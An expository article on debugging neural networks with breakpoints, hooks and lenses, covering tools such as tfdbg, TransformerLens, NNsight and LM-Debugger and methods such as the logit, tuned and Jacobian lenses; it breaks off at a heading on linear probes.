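# Interactive debugging of neural networks: pausing, inspecting, removing and swapping components to find the source of a failure

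## What it means to debug a trained network

Debugging a neural network means finding out why it gives a wrong output and correcting the cause. The word comes from ordinary programming, where a debugger is a tool for examining a program as it runs. With GDB, the GNU Debugger, a programmer can set a breakpoint to stop the program at a line or function (break). While the program is stopped, the programmer can print a variable's value (inspect) or change it (modify), as the GDB manual's chapter *Stopping and Continuing* explains. The programmer can then execute the next line (step) or let the program run on.

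A computer executes a neural network much as it executes any other program, so an engineer can pause the network and inspect, remove or swap its components. It is harder to reason about the results as a programmer would. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, a system for inspecting networks visually, define the debugging of deep learning models broadly, to cover errors in a model's architecture, behaviour or training data, during or after training. They add that, unlike in traditional software, an error often has no definite connection to its source. Interactive debugging in the style of GDB usually has a narrower scope. The engineer studies what happens between one input and one output after training, while the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed.

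In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave language models prompts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asked questions such as "Is it a financial institution?" The right answer is no, because the fishing rod indicates a river bank. A model that answers yes has taken "bank" in the wrong sense.

### From prompt to answer

Most current language models are transformers, and one run of a transformer from input to output is called a forward pass. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. At this point the vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about fishing as in one about mortgages, apart from any position information the model adds, so later steps have to determine which sense of the word applies.

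The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and a layer changes it only by adding to it. If h is the stream on entering a layer, the attention block turns it into h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) turns that into h′ + MLP(h′). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, show that the stream at any depth equals the original embeddings plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added up to there. Their equations leave out the normalisation steps, which for any one input amount roughly to a rescaling. This sum makes transformers convenient to take apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that it lets a researcher split the model's final prediction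 into contributions from individual components, where a component is any part of the network that can be addressed separately.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, all shorter vectors than those in the stream. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it may draw on, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each key, and applies the softmax function, which converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then sums the values with those weights, projects the result back to full width and adds it to the stream. Queries and keys thus determine where a head gets its information, and values determine what it passes on. In models that generate text, a mask excludes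 all later positions from the sum, so information can flow from "fishing" to "bank" and from "bank" to the question, but not from the question back to "bank".

An MLP block, by contrast, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Each entry of the long vector is a neuron, which adds a fixed vector of weights to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's value on that input. A component's activation is its output on a particular input, which is a single number for a neuron at one position and a vector for a head or a whole layer.

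After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token. Each additional token requires another forward pass.

### Logit difference

To judge whether an intervention helped, an engineer needs a finer measure than right or wrong. The usual one is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus that of a rival answer. If the fishing prompt gives the right answer, "no", a logit of 13 and the wrong answer, "yes", a logit of 14, the difference is −1. A single logit has no meaning on its own, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, but the difference between two logits equals the log-odds between the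 two answers (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). A difference of −1 makes "yes" about 2.7 times as probable as "no". If these are the only possible answers, "no" has a probability of 27%.

Suppose the engineer changes one activation and the difference rises from −1 to +1. The probability of "no" goes from 27% to 73%, and the answer flips. Had the difference started at +4, the same gain of 2 would have moved the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%, which would hardly show on a chart. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference partly for this reason. A transformer adds up the outputs of its components. Normalisation aside, each addition to the final stream shifts the logit difference by an amount that does not depend on what the other components have added. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that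 raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that only raises "yes" and "no" relative to all other words.

The logit difference can make damage look like partial repair. A model that answers wrongly puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so an intervention that damages the computation will tend to pull the two logits together. In the example, the difference would rise from −1 towards 0. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual answers' scores as well. The order of subtraction also varies between papers. Lepori and colleagues always subtract "no" from "yes", so on this question a wrong answer gives a positive difference.

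### What the four operations act on

To pause a network at a particular point, a user needs a name for that point. In the framework PyTorch, a network consists of modules nested inside other modules, each with a function that computes its output. The documentation page *Modules* (PyTorch, 2026) shows how to list them all under dotted names such as `net.l0`, the module `l0` inside the module `net`. Whoever writes the model's code chooses the names, so the stack of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 but `model.layers` in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that translates such variants into one scheme: `embed_tokens` for the embedding, `layers[i]` for a layer, `self_attn` and `mlp` for the blocks inside it, and `lm_head` for the unembedding. Single attention heads and neurons usually have no module name, so a user reaches them as slices of a larger array inside the attention or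 MLP block.

| Operation | In an ordinary program | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Break | Stop at a chosen line or function | Stop at a chosen module, or run the user's own code there |
| Step | Execute the next line | Run on to the next module or layer |
| Inspect | Print a variable | Read an activation |
| Modify | Assign a new value to a variable and continue | Overwrite an activation with zeros, an average or values from another run, and let the later layers compute from it |

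In PyTorch, the code a user runs at a breakpoint is a hook, a function that the framework calls just before or just after a module runs. The hook can return a value that replaces the module's input or output for the rest of the pass.

Debugging a network differs from debugging an ordinary program more than the table suggests. Programmers who step through an ordinary program learn much from seeing which branch it takes. A standard transformer has no such branches. It runs the same modules in the same order on every input, so a breakpoint at layer 12 always triggers, and any difference between a good run and a bad one must be in the values. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, are a partial exception.) These values have no names like `account_type` to give a fair idea of what they hold, so an engineer who reads the stream at "bank" gets a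 few thousand unlabeled numbers. Looking at single neurons doesn't solve this because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to people.

Someone debugging a network can modify it by overwriting an activation, which affects one run, or by changing a weight, which affects every later run, including runs on inputs the model was getting right.

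### Three things that can be wrong

When a model gives a bad answer, the fault may be an implementation bug, meaning that the code computes something other than the network its designers intended. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one in vLLM, a popular program for running language models efficiently. The bug cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, by nearly 30% without producing an error message. Asked to price a sandwich order, the model worked out the cost of each item correctly, then added up the wrong figures and arrived at $100. The same model gave $29 when run in Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library. The $100 answer looks like a mistake in the model's reasoning, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found that vLLM was misusing sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a token can attend.

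Such a bug is tractable because correct intermediate values exist. A trusted implementation of the same network can serve as an oracle, a source of known-correct results, and an engineer can compare the two programs component by component until they diverge. But *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts the bugs that raise no error into nine categories and finds that eight lack a general oracle, because what counts as correct depends on the function and the context of the call. Even in those cases, someone can in principle work out what the code should have computed.

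In a learned failure, such as the misreading of "bank", the code is correct but the model's answer is wrong. A second correct implementation would give the same wrong answer, so comparing implementations doesn't reveal the cause. There is also no line of code to correct, because the few lines that define an attention block run in every layer on every prompt, including prompts where the model reads "bank" correctly. The behaviour depends on the weights, which nobody wrote; as Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

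For the same reason, there is no specification of the right intermediate value. The output has one if somebody knows the answer, and on the fishing prompt it should be "no". But nothing specifies what the stream at "bank" should contain after layer 12, and many different vectors there might lead to "no". An engineer who pauses the model at that point has to compare the vector with something else, for example the vector from a run of the same model on a similar prompt that it answers correctly. The comparison can show that the two runs differ, but not whether the difference is an error, and I think this is the main reason networks are difficult to debug.

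The third possibility is that the fault lies in the researcher's explanation of the model. Someone may conclude that a certain head carries the fishing context to "bank" and be wrong, or be right but miss four other heads that do the same. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that identifies an MLP block as the place where a model retrieves facts about Paris. The block may well do this, but the analysis doesn't show whether other pathways contribute. They also warn that some features researchers extract from activations (patterns that supposedly stand for one concept each) may have no causal role or may be illusory, and that even a well-confirmed mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

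The phrase "where interpretation fails" is therefore ambiguous. It can refer to the model's interpretation of its input, which fails at the layer and position where "bank" acquires the wrong sense or doesn't acquire the right one. It can also refer to the researcher's interpretation of the model, which fails where the explanation stops matching the computation. Debugging has to deal with both, because anyone trying to locate a misreading relies on an explanation that may be false.

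The faults can also occur together. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations as a plain array instead of a tuple containing the array. Experimental code that took the first item of the tuple would now take the first slice of the array, and could keep running. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The models' computations had not changed, so the bugs were in the tools researchers were using to explain them.

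## Pausing a network at a named computation

Some early deep learning frameworks made it hard to stop a network partway. In 2016, a program using Google's TensorFlow first built a dataflow graph. Each node was an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the edges carried tensors (arrays of numbers) between operations. The program then called `Session.run()`, which executed the graph and returned only the final values the programmer had asked for.

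Ordinary debuggers could not show what happened inside TensorFlow's `Session.run()`, as Cai, Breck and colleagues explained in *TensorFlow Debugger* (2016). Python's debugger, pdb, saw the call as a single statement because it had no access to the runtime, the C++ program that ran the computation graph. GDB could examine the C++ program but could not organise what it found by node and tensor. The runtime also rewrote the graph to make it faster and executed it in several threads at once, so a debugger had no obvious next line to step to.

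### TensorFlow's stepping debugger

Cai and colleagues' debugger, tfdbg, includes a tool called the NodeStepper, which splits one run into a series of smaller ones. Suppose a graph multiplies an input by a weight matrix at a node named `MatMul` and adds a bias at a node named `Add`. An engineer can instruct the NodeStepper to continue to `MatMul`. It runs only the nodes needed to reach that point, caches their outputs and stops. The engineer can read the product, overwrite it with other numbers and continue to `Add`, which uses the new numbers without repeating the multiplication. If a node changes the weights during training, the NodeStepper has to discard any cached output that depended on the old ones.

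The NodeStepper could supply any node with any inputs, so the engineer could also return to a node that had already run or jump ahead to one whose inputs did not exist yet. The NodeStepper worked only on a single machine. According to Cai's *Debug TensorFlow Models with tfdbg* (2017), one extra line of code in the released version opened a command-line debugger at each call to `Session.run()`, and typing `invoke_stepper` started the stepper.

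Breakpoints can be conditional. The NodeStepper can stop at a node with a given name or type, or at one whose output meets a condition. Another tool, the RunStepper, pauses between calls to `Session.run()`, which during training usually means between steps. It can stop when any tensor in the graph contains an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0), or when the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) starts to rise.

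Eric Jang wrote *TensorDebugger* (TDB), a separate early debugger for TensorFlow. When execution hit a breakpoint, TDB returned the status `PAUSED`. The user could then type `tdb.c()` to continue or `tdb.s()` to evaluate one more node. Jang no longer maintains TDB and refers users to tfdbg.

TensorFlow's later tool, Debugger V2, records a run for inspection afterwards instead of pausing it. A TensorFlow tutorial uses it on a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The network's accuracy drops to about 10% after the first step and stays there, which is no better than guessing. The recording shows 499 tensors with infinities or NaNs. The earliest is the output of a logarithm, which contains one −∞ because one of the input probabilities is exactly 0. Keeping the probabilities above a small positive number fixes the bug. On a GPU, recording slows the training of a transformer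 by 15% to about 50%, depending on how much detail the user chooses to record.

This search works because a NaN is almost always an error, whatever the network is for. To make a debugger stop at a misreading of "bank", an engineer would first have to find out how the model represents the two senses of the word.

### Hooks in PyTorch

PyTorch normally executes each operation as soon as Python reaches it, so a programmer can use Python's debugger, pdb, to set a breakpoint in the function that computes a layer and look at the tensors there. This requires editing the model's source code, but using hooks does not.

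*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the model Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in layer 16 to 10 inverts the meaning of the output, so the model produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The steps with plain PyTorch hooks are as follows.

1. Find the module. The three neurons are entries in the input to `model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj`, the MLP's second matrix.
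2. Write the function. It receives the module and its input, and assigns 10 to entries 394, 5490 and 8929 at the last token position.
3. Attach it with `register_forward_pre_hook`, which returns a handle.
4. Run the model. When the pass reaches `down_proj`, PyTorch calls the function and then does the multiplication with the altered input. All later layers compute from the result.
5. Call `remove()` on the handle. Otherwise the three neurons stay at 10 in every later run too.

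The hook above is a pre-hook. A forward hook runs after the module and receives its output as well as its input. A hook that returns nothing leaves the values unchanged unless it edits the tensor in place, as the one above does. If an engineer saves an activation without copying it and then edits the same tensor in place, the saved "original" can change too.

PyTorch hooks can only run where a module starts or ends, but engineers often want to see what happens inside one. TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, solves this by adding hook points. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a module that returns its input unchanged and exists only to give hooks a named place to attach. The name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` refers to the residual stream after layer 5, and `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` refers to the outputs of that layer's attention heads before the model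 projects them back to full width. `run_with_cache` runs a prompt and returns the logits and the activations at every hook point. `run_with_hooks` attaches the user's functions for one pass and then removes them.

Before version 3.0, released in April 2026, TransformerLens reimplemented every model it supported. This gave all models the same hook names, but any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug, according to Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*. The library can now wrap the original Hugging Face model instead, and it does so for 48 architectures. The old loader also rewrote a model's weights by default, for example by merging the normalisation weights into neighbouring matrices. The new one does this only if the user asks. These rewrites don't change the model's predictions, but they do change some intermediate values, so an activation saved under version 2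 may differ from the same activation under version 3 even when nothing is wrong.

### User code that waits for the model

Writing a separate function for every hook becomes awkward when the user needs to read activations in one place, make a decision and change activations in another. NNsight lets the user write these steps in order, as if the model were paused. The library comes from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing project at Northeastern University. The example below uses the syntax in NDIF's *nnsight* for version 0.8.4, from November 2026. It reads the residual stream at "bank" after one layer of GPT-2 and sets it to zero three layers later, only to show how an edit works.

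```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank"):
    before = model.transformer.h[3].output[:, -1].save()  # read the stream at "bank"
    model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1] = 0              # overwrite it three layers later
    logits = model.output.logits.save()                   # let the remaining layers run

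print(before.shape)  # torch.Size([1, 768])
```

According to the page for an earlier version, 0.6.2, of NDIF's *nnsight*, the library captures the lines inside the `with` block and runs them in a worker thread instead of letting Python execute them in place. The thread, a separate sequence of instructions within the same program, reaches `h[3].output` and waits. The forward pass then runs until layer 3 has finished, and a PyTorch hook there passes the output to the thread. The thread saves the slice for "bank", moves on to `h[6].output` and waits again while the model continues. Values that the user hasn't marked with `.save()` disappear at the end of the block.

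The user therefore has to access modules in the order the model runs them. If the first two lines of the block were swapped, the thread would wait for layer 6 and then request the output of layer 3, which would already have run. NNsight reports this as an `OutOfOrderError`.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published in 2024, the library first turned the user's code into a graph of planned operations, so the code had no actual numbers while the library built the graph. With the worker thread, the code now receives the real tensor, so an ordinary `if` statement can serve as a conditional breakpoint. For example, the code can change an activation only when the activation's length exceeds some limit.

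The two versions of the page also differ in NDIF's code for zeroing a GPT-2 layer, which is `output[0][:] = 0` for version 0.6.2 but `output[:] = 0` for 0.8.4, because the layer no longer returns a tuple. This resembles the Hugging Face change Dumas reported. The old line still runs, but `output[0]` now selects the first prompt in the batch, so the edit works as before on a single prompt but misses the second of two without raising an error.

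NNsight's `.source` gives access to the computations inside a module, and is the closest equivalent of setting a breakpoint on a line of code. It rewrites the module's forward function so that every operation gets a name and a hook. Printing `model.transformer.h[0].attn.source` lists the code of GPT-2's first attention block with these names as labels. For example, `attention_interface_0` labels the call that computes attention, and the user can read that call's output the same way as a module's output.

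The library can also step through generation token by token. Inside a `model.generate(...)` block, a loop over `tracer.iter[:5]` runs its body once for each of the first five new tokens, and a condition on the step number can limit an edit to one of them, such as the third. NDIF advises giving the loop an upper limit, because an open-ended loop keeps waiting for more tokens and the code after it never runs.

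A hook can also miss its target during generation. Most software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so the first pass processes the whole prompt and each later pass processes only the newest token. A hook set to the original position of "bank" will therefore find that token only in the first pass. An edit made there still affects later tokens, because the layers above it compute their keys and values for "bank" from the edited stream, and all later tokens use those keys and values.

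### Live pauses and scripted callbacks

TDB and the NodeStepper offer a live pause, in which the program waits while the engineer looks at a value and decides what to do next. A hook is a callback that the engineer writes in advance to run at a given point, and the run finishes without stopping for input. NNsight code reads like a live session, but the model waits for a thread rather than for the engineer's input. To get a live pause in PyTorch, an engineer can call Python's `breakpoint()` inside a hook, which opens pdb with the activation available to inspect.

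Scripted callbacks have become the usual method in research on language models, probably because a forward pass is so short. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used NNsight to time activation patching, a standard experiment that copies activations between runs, on Llama-3.1-8B. A batch of 32 prompts took about a third of a second on high-end GPUs. At that speed, rerunning an edited script is easier than holding a half-finished pass in memory. A script can also be applied to a thousand prompts and leaves an exact record of what the engineer did, which typed commands often don't. A live pause is still useful when the engineer doesn't yet know what to look for, such as when checking by hand whether a tensor has the expected shape.

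### Compiled models and fast servers

Hooks are Python functions, but the fastest ways of running a model avoid Python. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, converts the model's code into an optimised graph and fuses neighbouring operations, so some intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory. Inference servers such as vLLM also record the sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and then replay it without returning to Python, so ordinary hooks don't run during a replay. TensorFlow users had much the same problem in 2016.

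To watch a node, tfdbg inserted two extra nodes into the graph, one to copy the tensor and one to export the copy. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a system that does something similar for current models. Its hook points are GPU operations inside the compiled graph. Each copies its tensor to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a background thread moves the copies to the computer's main memory while the model keeps running. With seven hooks per layer, DMI-Lib added an average overhead of 3.6% in offline tests on three models, compared with 47% for ordinary PyTorch hooks and 62% for NNsight. The difference matters to a company that wants to monitor every request, but even 62% is negligible for someone debugging one prompt, when a pass takes a fraction of a second. DMI-Lib only reads activations,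 so it cannot replace the other two tools for experiments that change activations.

A hook can slightly alter the computation it observes. If it sits between two operations that the compiler would have fused, the intermediate result has to be written to memory, which may round it from 32 bits to 16. Yu and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen3 model in vLLM. Most hooks left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on queries and keys changed it in 16-bit precision, though not in 32-bit. Hooks could not read attention scores at either precision, because vLLM uses fused attention routines that never store the full set of scores. An engineer who needs the scores has to switch to a slower attention routine or recompute them from the queries and keys.

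Debugging inside the server is sometimes unavoidable. The Gemma 3 bug that produced the $100 sandwich order existed only in vLLM, so hooks on the Hugging Face version would have shown nothing wrong. But vLLM by itself does not let users read or change important internal states (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). Their plug-in, developed at IBM, adds this ability. In tests that Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, the plug-in increased the time to the first token from 12 to 34 milliseconds to between 152 and 252 milliseconds, at one request per second. Version 1, which Ko and colleagues described in November, builds the reading and editing operations into the CUDA graph and, they report, slows generation only a little. Users can still attach ordinary PyTorch hooks, but those work only in eager mode, with CUDA graphs turned off.

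For compiled code outside a server, PyTorch introduced a set of inspection tools in May 2026. A plain `print()` inside a compiled function causes a graph break, which means that the compiler splits the program in two and returns to Python in the middle, losing much of the benefit of compiling. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* presents four alternatives that cause no break:

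- `torch._higher_order_ops.print` prints a tensor during the forward pass.
- `@leaf_function` marks a Python function that the compiler should call without looking inside, so the function can write to a file or compute a statistic.
- `debug_grad_log` prints the size of the gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights.
- `install_debug_prints` adds printing to every module of a model.

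These tools are more like print statements than breakpoints, since they report values without interfering with the computation. The compiled examples all use a setting called `aot_eager`, which captures the graph but doesn't generate fused GPU code, so they don't show how much the tools slow down or disturb a fully optimised model. An engineer who suspects the compiler can compare values from the compiled and uncompiled models.

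### Memory, split models and remote access

Storing everything at once is tempting, and for the residual stream of a medium-sized model it is affordable. A model with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, at 2 bytes per number, needs the following for a prompt of 1,000 tokens:

32 layers × 1,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 262,144,000 bytes, or about 262 MB.

The stream at a single position, such as "bank", takes a thousandth of that. Attention weights take much more memory because every head has one for each pair of positions. With 32 heads per layer, a full set for the same prompt takes 32 × 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 bytes, about 2 GB, and doubling the length of the prompt quadruples it. For this reason, TransformerLens lets users name the activations they want to keep. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates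 that storing one kind of activation for 1,500 tokens takes 1.97 GB in a larger model, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Storing the separate attention and MLP outputs as well brings the total to about 5.9 GB.

A model of that size usually doesn't fit on one GPU. Tensor parallelism, a common solution, divides the matrices within each layer among several GPUs, so that each computes only some of the heads and neurons. A hook on one GPU may then capture only a slice of the activation. DMI-Lib labels each slice with its GPU so that the user can reassemble them, and PyTorch's new print operator shows which GPU each line comes from. When TransformerLens 3.0 came out, its new loader did not yet support spreading a model over several devices.

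Reading activations during generation is harder still, because the software discards them after each token. Desai and colleagues' method saves the newest token's activations as generation proceeds. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 4 seconds to generate and analyse 100 tokens, compared with 166 seconds for an older method, adapted to several GPUs, that repeats the forward pass for each layer it reads.

Many researchers lack the hardware for this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. NDIF therefore hosts large models and offers free access for research. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern runs the service with the Delta supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois. The hosted models include Llama-3.1-405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and users can have other open models loaded on demand (NDIF's *Unlock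 the mysteries inside large-scale AI*). When a user adds `remote=True` to an NNsight trace, the server runs the code and returns only what the user marked with `.save()`. If the experiment computes a logit difference on the server, it can return a single number per prompt instead of gigabytes of activations.

In the 2024 tests, sending an experiment to NDIF added about the same delay whatever the size of the model, and running remotely was faster than running locally for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Many users share one copy of each model. Live pauses would make this sharing difficult, because one person paused at a breakpoint could hold up everyone else. NDIF can host only models whose weights are public, so it offers no access to the internals of proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

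## Reading the intermediate state layer by layer

An engineer who pauses the small version of GPT-2 at the word "bank" gets a vector of 768 unlabeled numbers. The engineer can partly interpret them with the model's unembedding matrix, which converts a vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so the engineer can apply the matrix to a vector from any layer, not just the last.

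### The logit lens

This method, the logit lens, dates from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. Its formula is

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at one position, norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain why this can work. The final stream equals h_ℓ plus whatever the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. In GPT-2, these predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one.

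The logit lens shows a prediction of the next token, which may reveal little about the meaning of the current one. After "I see a bank", for example, the next token is probably a full stop whichever sense of "bank" is meant. The end of the question is a better place to look because the model is about to answer there. Suppose the logit difference at that position, "no" minus "yes", is +2 after layer 14 and −1 after the final layer. That would suggest that the model had reached the right answer, "no", and later layers overturned it.

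Readouts from early layers are less reliable. The later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and leaving it out gives the unembedding matrix an input unlike any it received in training. Different layers may also represent the same thing in different directions, so the direction for "river" after layer 3 may not be the one the matrix converts into "river". A few entries of the stream vary far more than the rest and can distort the result.

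On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens also favoured some words whatever the text. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the averages with those of the model's real output. The KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

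Such a bias can look like a mistake by the model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a test on a language model that receives images through an adapter. For pictures of cats without dogs, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the part of the image showing the cat until about layer 45. Another method, the Jacobian lens, could distinguish cats from dogs from the first layer. An engineer using only the logit lens might wrongly conclude that the model first mistook the cat for a dog and later corrected itself.

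### What each MLP block adds

The logit lens shows the state after a layer but not what changed it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, present an interactive tool that reads the changes too. It splits an MLP block's output into one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the stream entering the block, kᵢ holds neuron i's input weights and f is the nonlinear function. Geva and colleagues call the neuron's fixed output weights, vᵢ, its value vector, and its activation on this input, mᵢ, its coefficient. Multiplying vᵢ by the embedding matrix, which GPT-2 also uses for unembedding, gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as the neuron's label. "Buyers", for example, is a top token for L12D659, which is value vector 659 in layer 12.

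For each layer, LM-Debugger lists the top tokens before and after the MLP block and the ten value vectors that contribute most. Geva and colleagues traced the prompt "This book is for" through a 24-layer version of GPT-2. The prompt can continue with a purpose ("sale") or a person ("beginners").

| Layer | Top tokens before the MLP block | Top tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | example, the, instance, purposes | example, the, instance, all |
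| 10 | the, sale, example, a | the, sale, a, example |
| 15 | sale, the, anyone, use | sale, anyone, the, ages |
| 20 | beginners, anyone, adults, sale | anyone, beginners, adults, readers |

The top tokens mostly concern purpose up to layer 11. From layer 12 they shift gradually towards people, and at layer 18 "sale" is no longer the top token. The labels of the main value vectors change similarly, from "instance" in layer 2 to a mixture of "sale" and "readers" in layer 16 and "people" in layer 20.

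Neither continuation is wrong, so the trace shows GPT-2 resolving an ambiguity rather than making an error. The trace also leaves out the attention blocks. If a word enters the list between one MLP block and the next, attention must have put it there, but the tool doesn't show which head was responsible or which token the information came from. This is a serious gap for a failure like the misreading of "bank", where attention has to carry context from "fishing" to "bank".

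LM-Debugger also has a switch for each value vector. Turning a vector on sets its coefficient to the largest one in that layer, and turning it off sets the coefficient to zero. The setting applies to all the text the model generates. Given "My wife is working as a", GPT-2 ranked "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress" highest. Geva and colleagues searched the labels of all value vectors for "software", "developer" and "engineer", chose L10D3141 and L17D115, and turned both on. The top tokens became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer", although the two vectors are only 0.002% of the model's value vectors.

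These were demonstrations rather than controlled tests, since Geva and colleagues give no success rate over a large set of prompts and no comparison with randomly chosen vectors. In a second demonstration, they turned on five or six vectors to make restaurant reviews positive or negative. This worked in all the examples they print, though one positive review is repetitive ("good, good food, good staff, good people").

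The occupation example doesn't explain GPT-2's original answer either. A vector labelled "software" pushes the output towards software words regardless of what produced "nurse". To diagnose the original prediction, an engineer would have to turn off the vectors that seem to promote "nurse" and see whether the word's probability falls.

Labels of this kind are useful only if a neuron has a reasonably consistent meaning, which Barez and colleagues doubt for many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models trained to split activations into separate concepts.

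### Lenses fitted to each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, adds a translation step for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ until the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Fitting them for every layer takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs, and the resulting tuned lens is much less biased than the logit lens. To check that the lens used the same information as the model, the researchers removed directions from the stream at one layer of Pythia 410M. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

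The tuned lens can also show a failure that develops partway through the network. When Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts containing examples with wrong answers, accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance by the last layer.

A lens trained to match the model's final output may show that output at layers where the model hasn't computed it yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer on prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps. For example, if prompts about fishing usually lead to "no", a tuned lens could learn to produce "no" from a vector that contains only "fishing".

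Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). A token scores high if the vector tends to make the model produce that token, either next or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing.

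Counting later tokens helps with cases like "bank", since "river" can appear in the readout without being the next word. It also seems to account for most of the improvement over the logit lens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, notes that versions restricted to a single token only mildly outperform the logit lens in the paper's tests.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. They read the stream in the middle of the word "crookedly". Successive layers gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and the last few gave "edly", the token the model was about to write. If the result were wrong, an engineer could use such a sequence to see whether the squaring or the subtraction had gone wrong.

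In roughly the first third of the layers, though, Jacobian readouts are mostly noise. *R-Lens* suggests that this is partly due to the method, because errors build up as the calculation works backwards from the last layer. The R-lens simplifies that calculation. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first shows it at layer 14. The R-lens had no such advantage on the smallest models in the comparison.

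The newer Jacobian lens does not always outperform the logit lens. In *J-Lens*, a failed replication on GPT-2, it did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The image experiment also had mixed results. On three Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens distinguished dogs from cats better in the late layers. An engineer could reasonably apply both lenses to the same activations, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page provides ready-made matrices for 36 open models.

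### Linear probes

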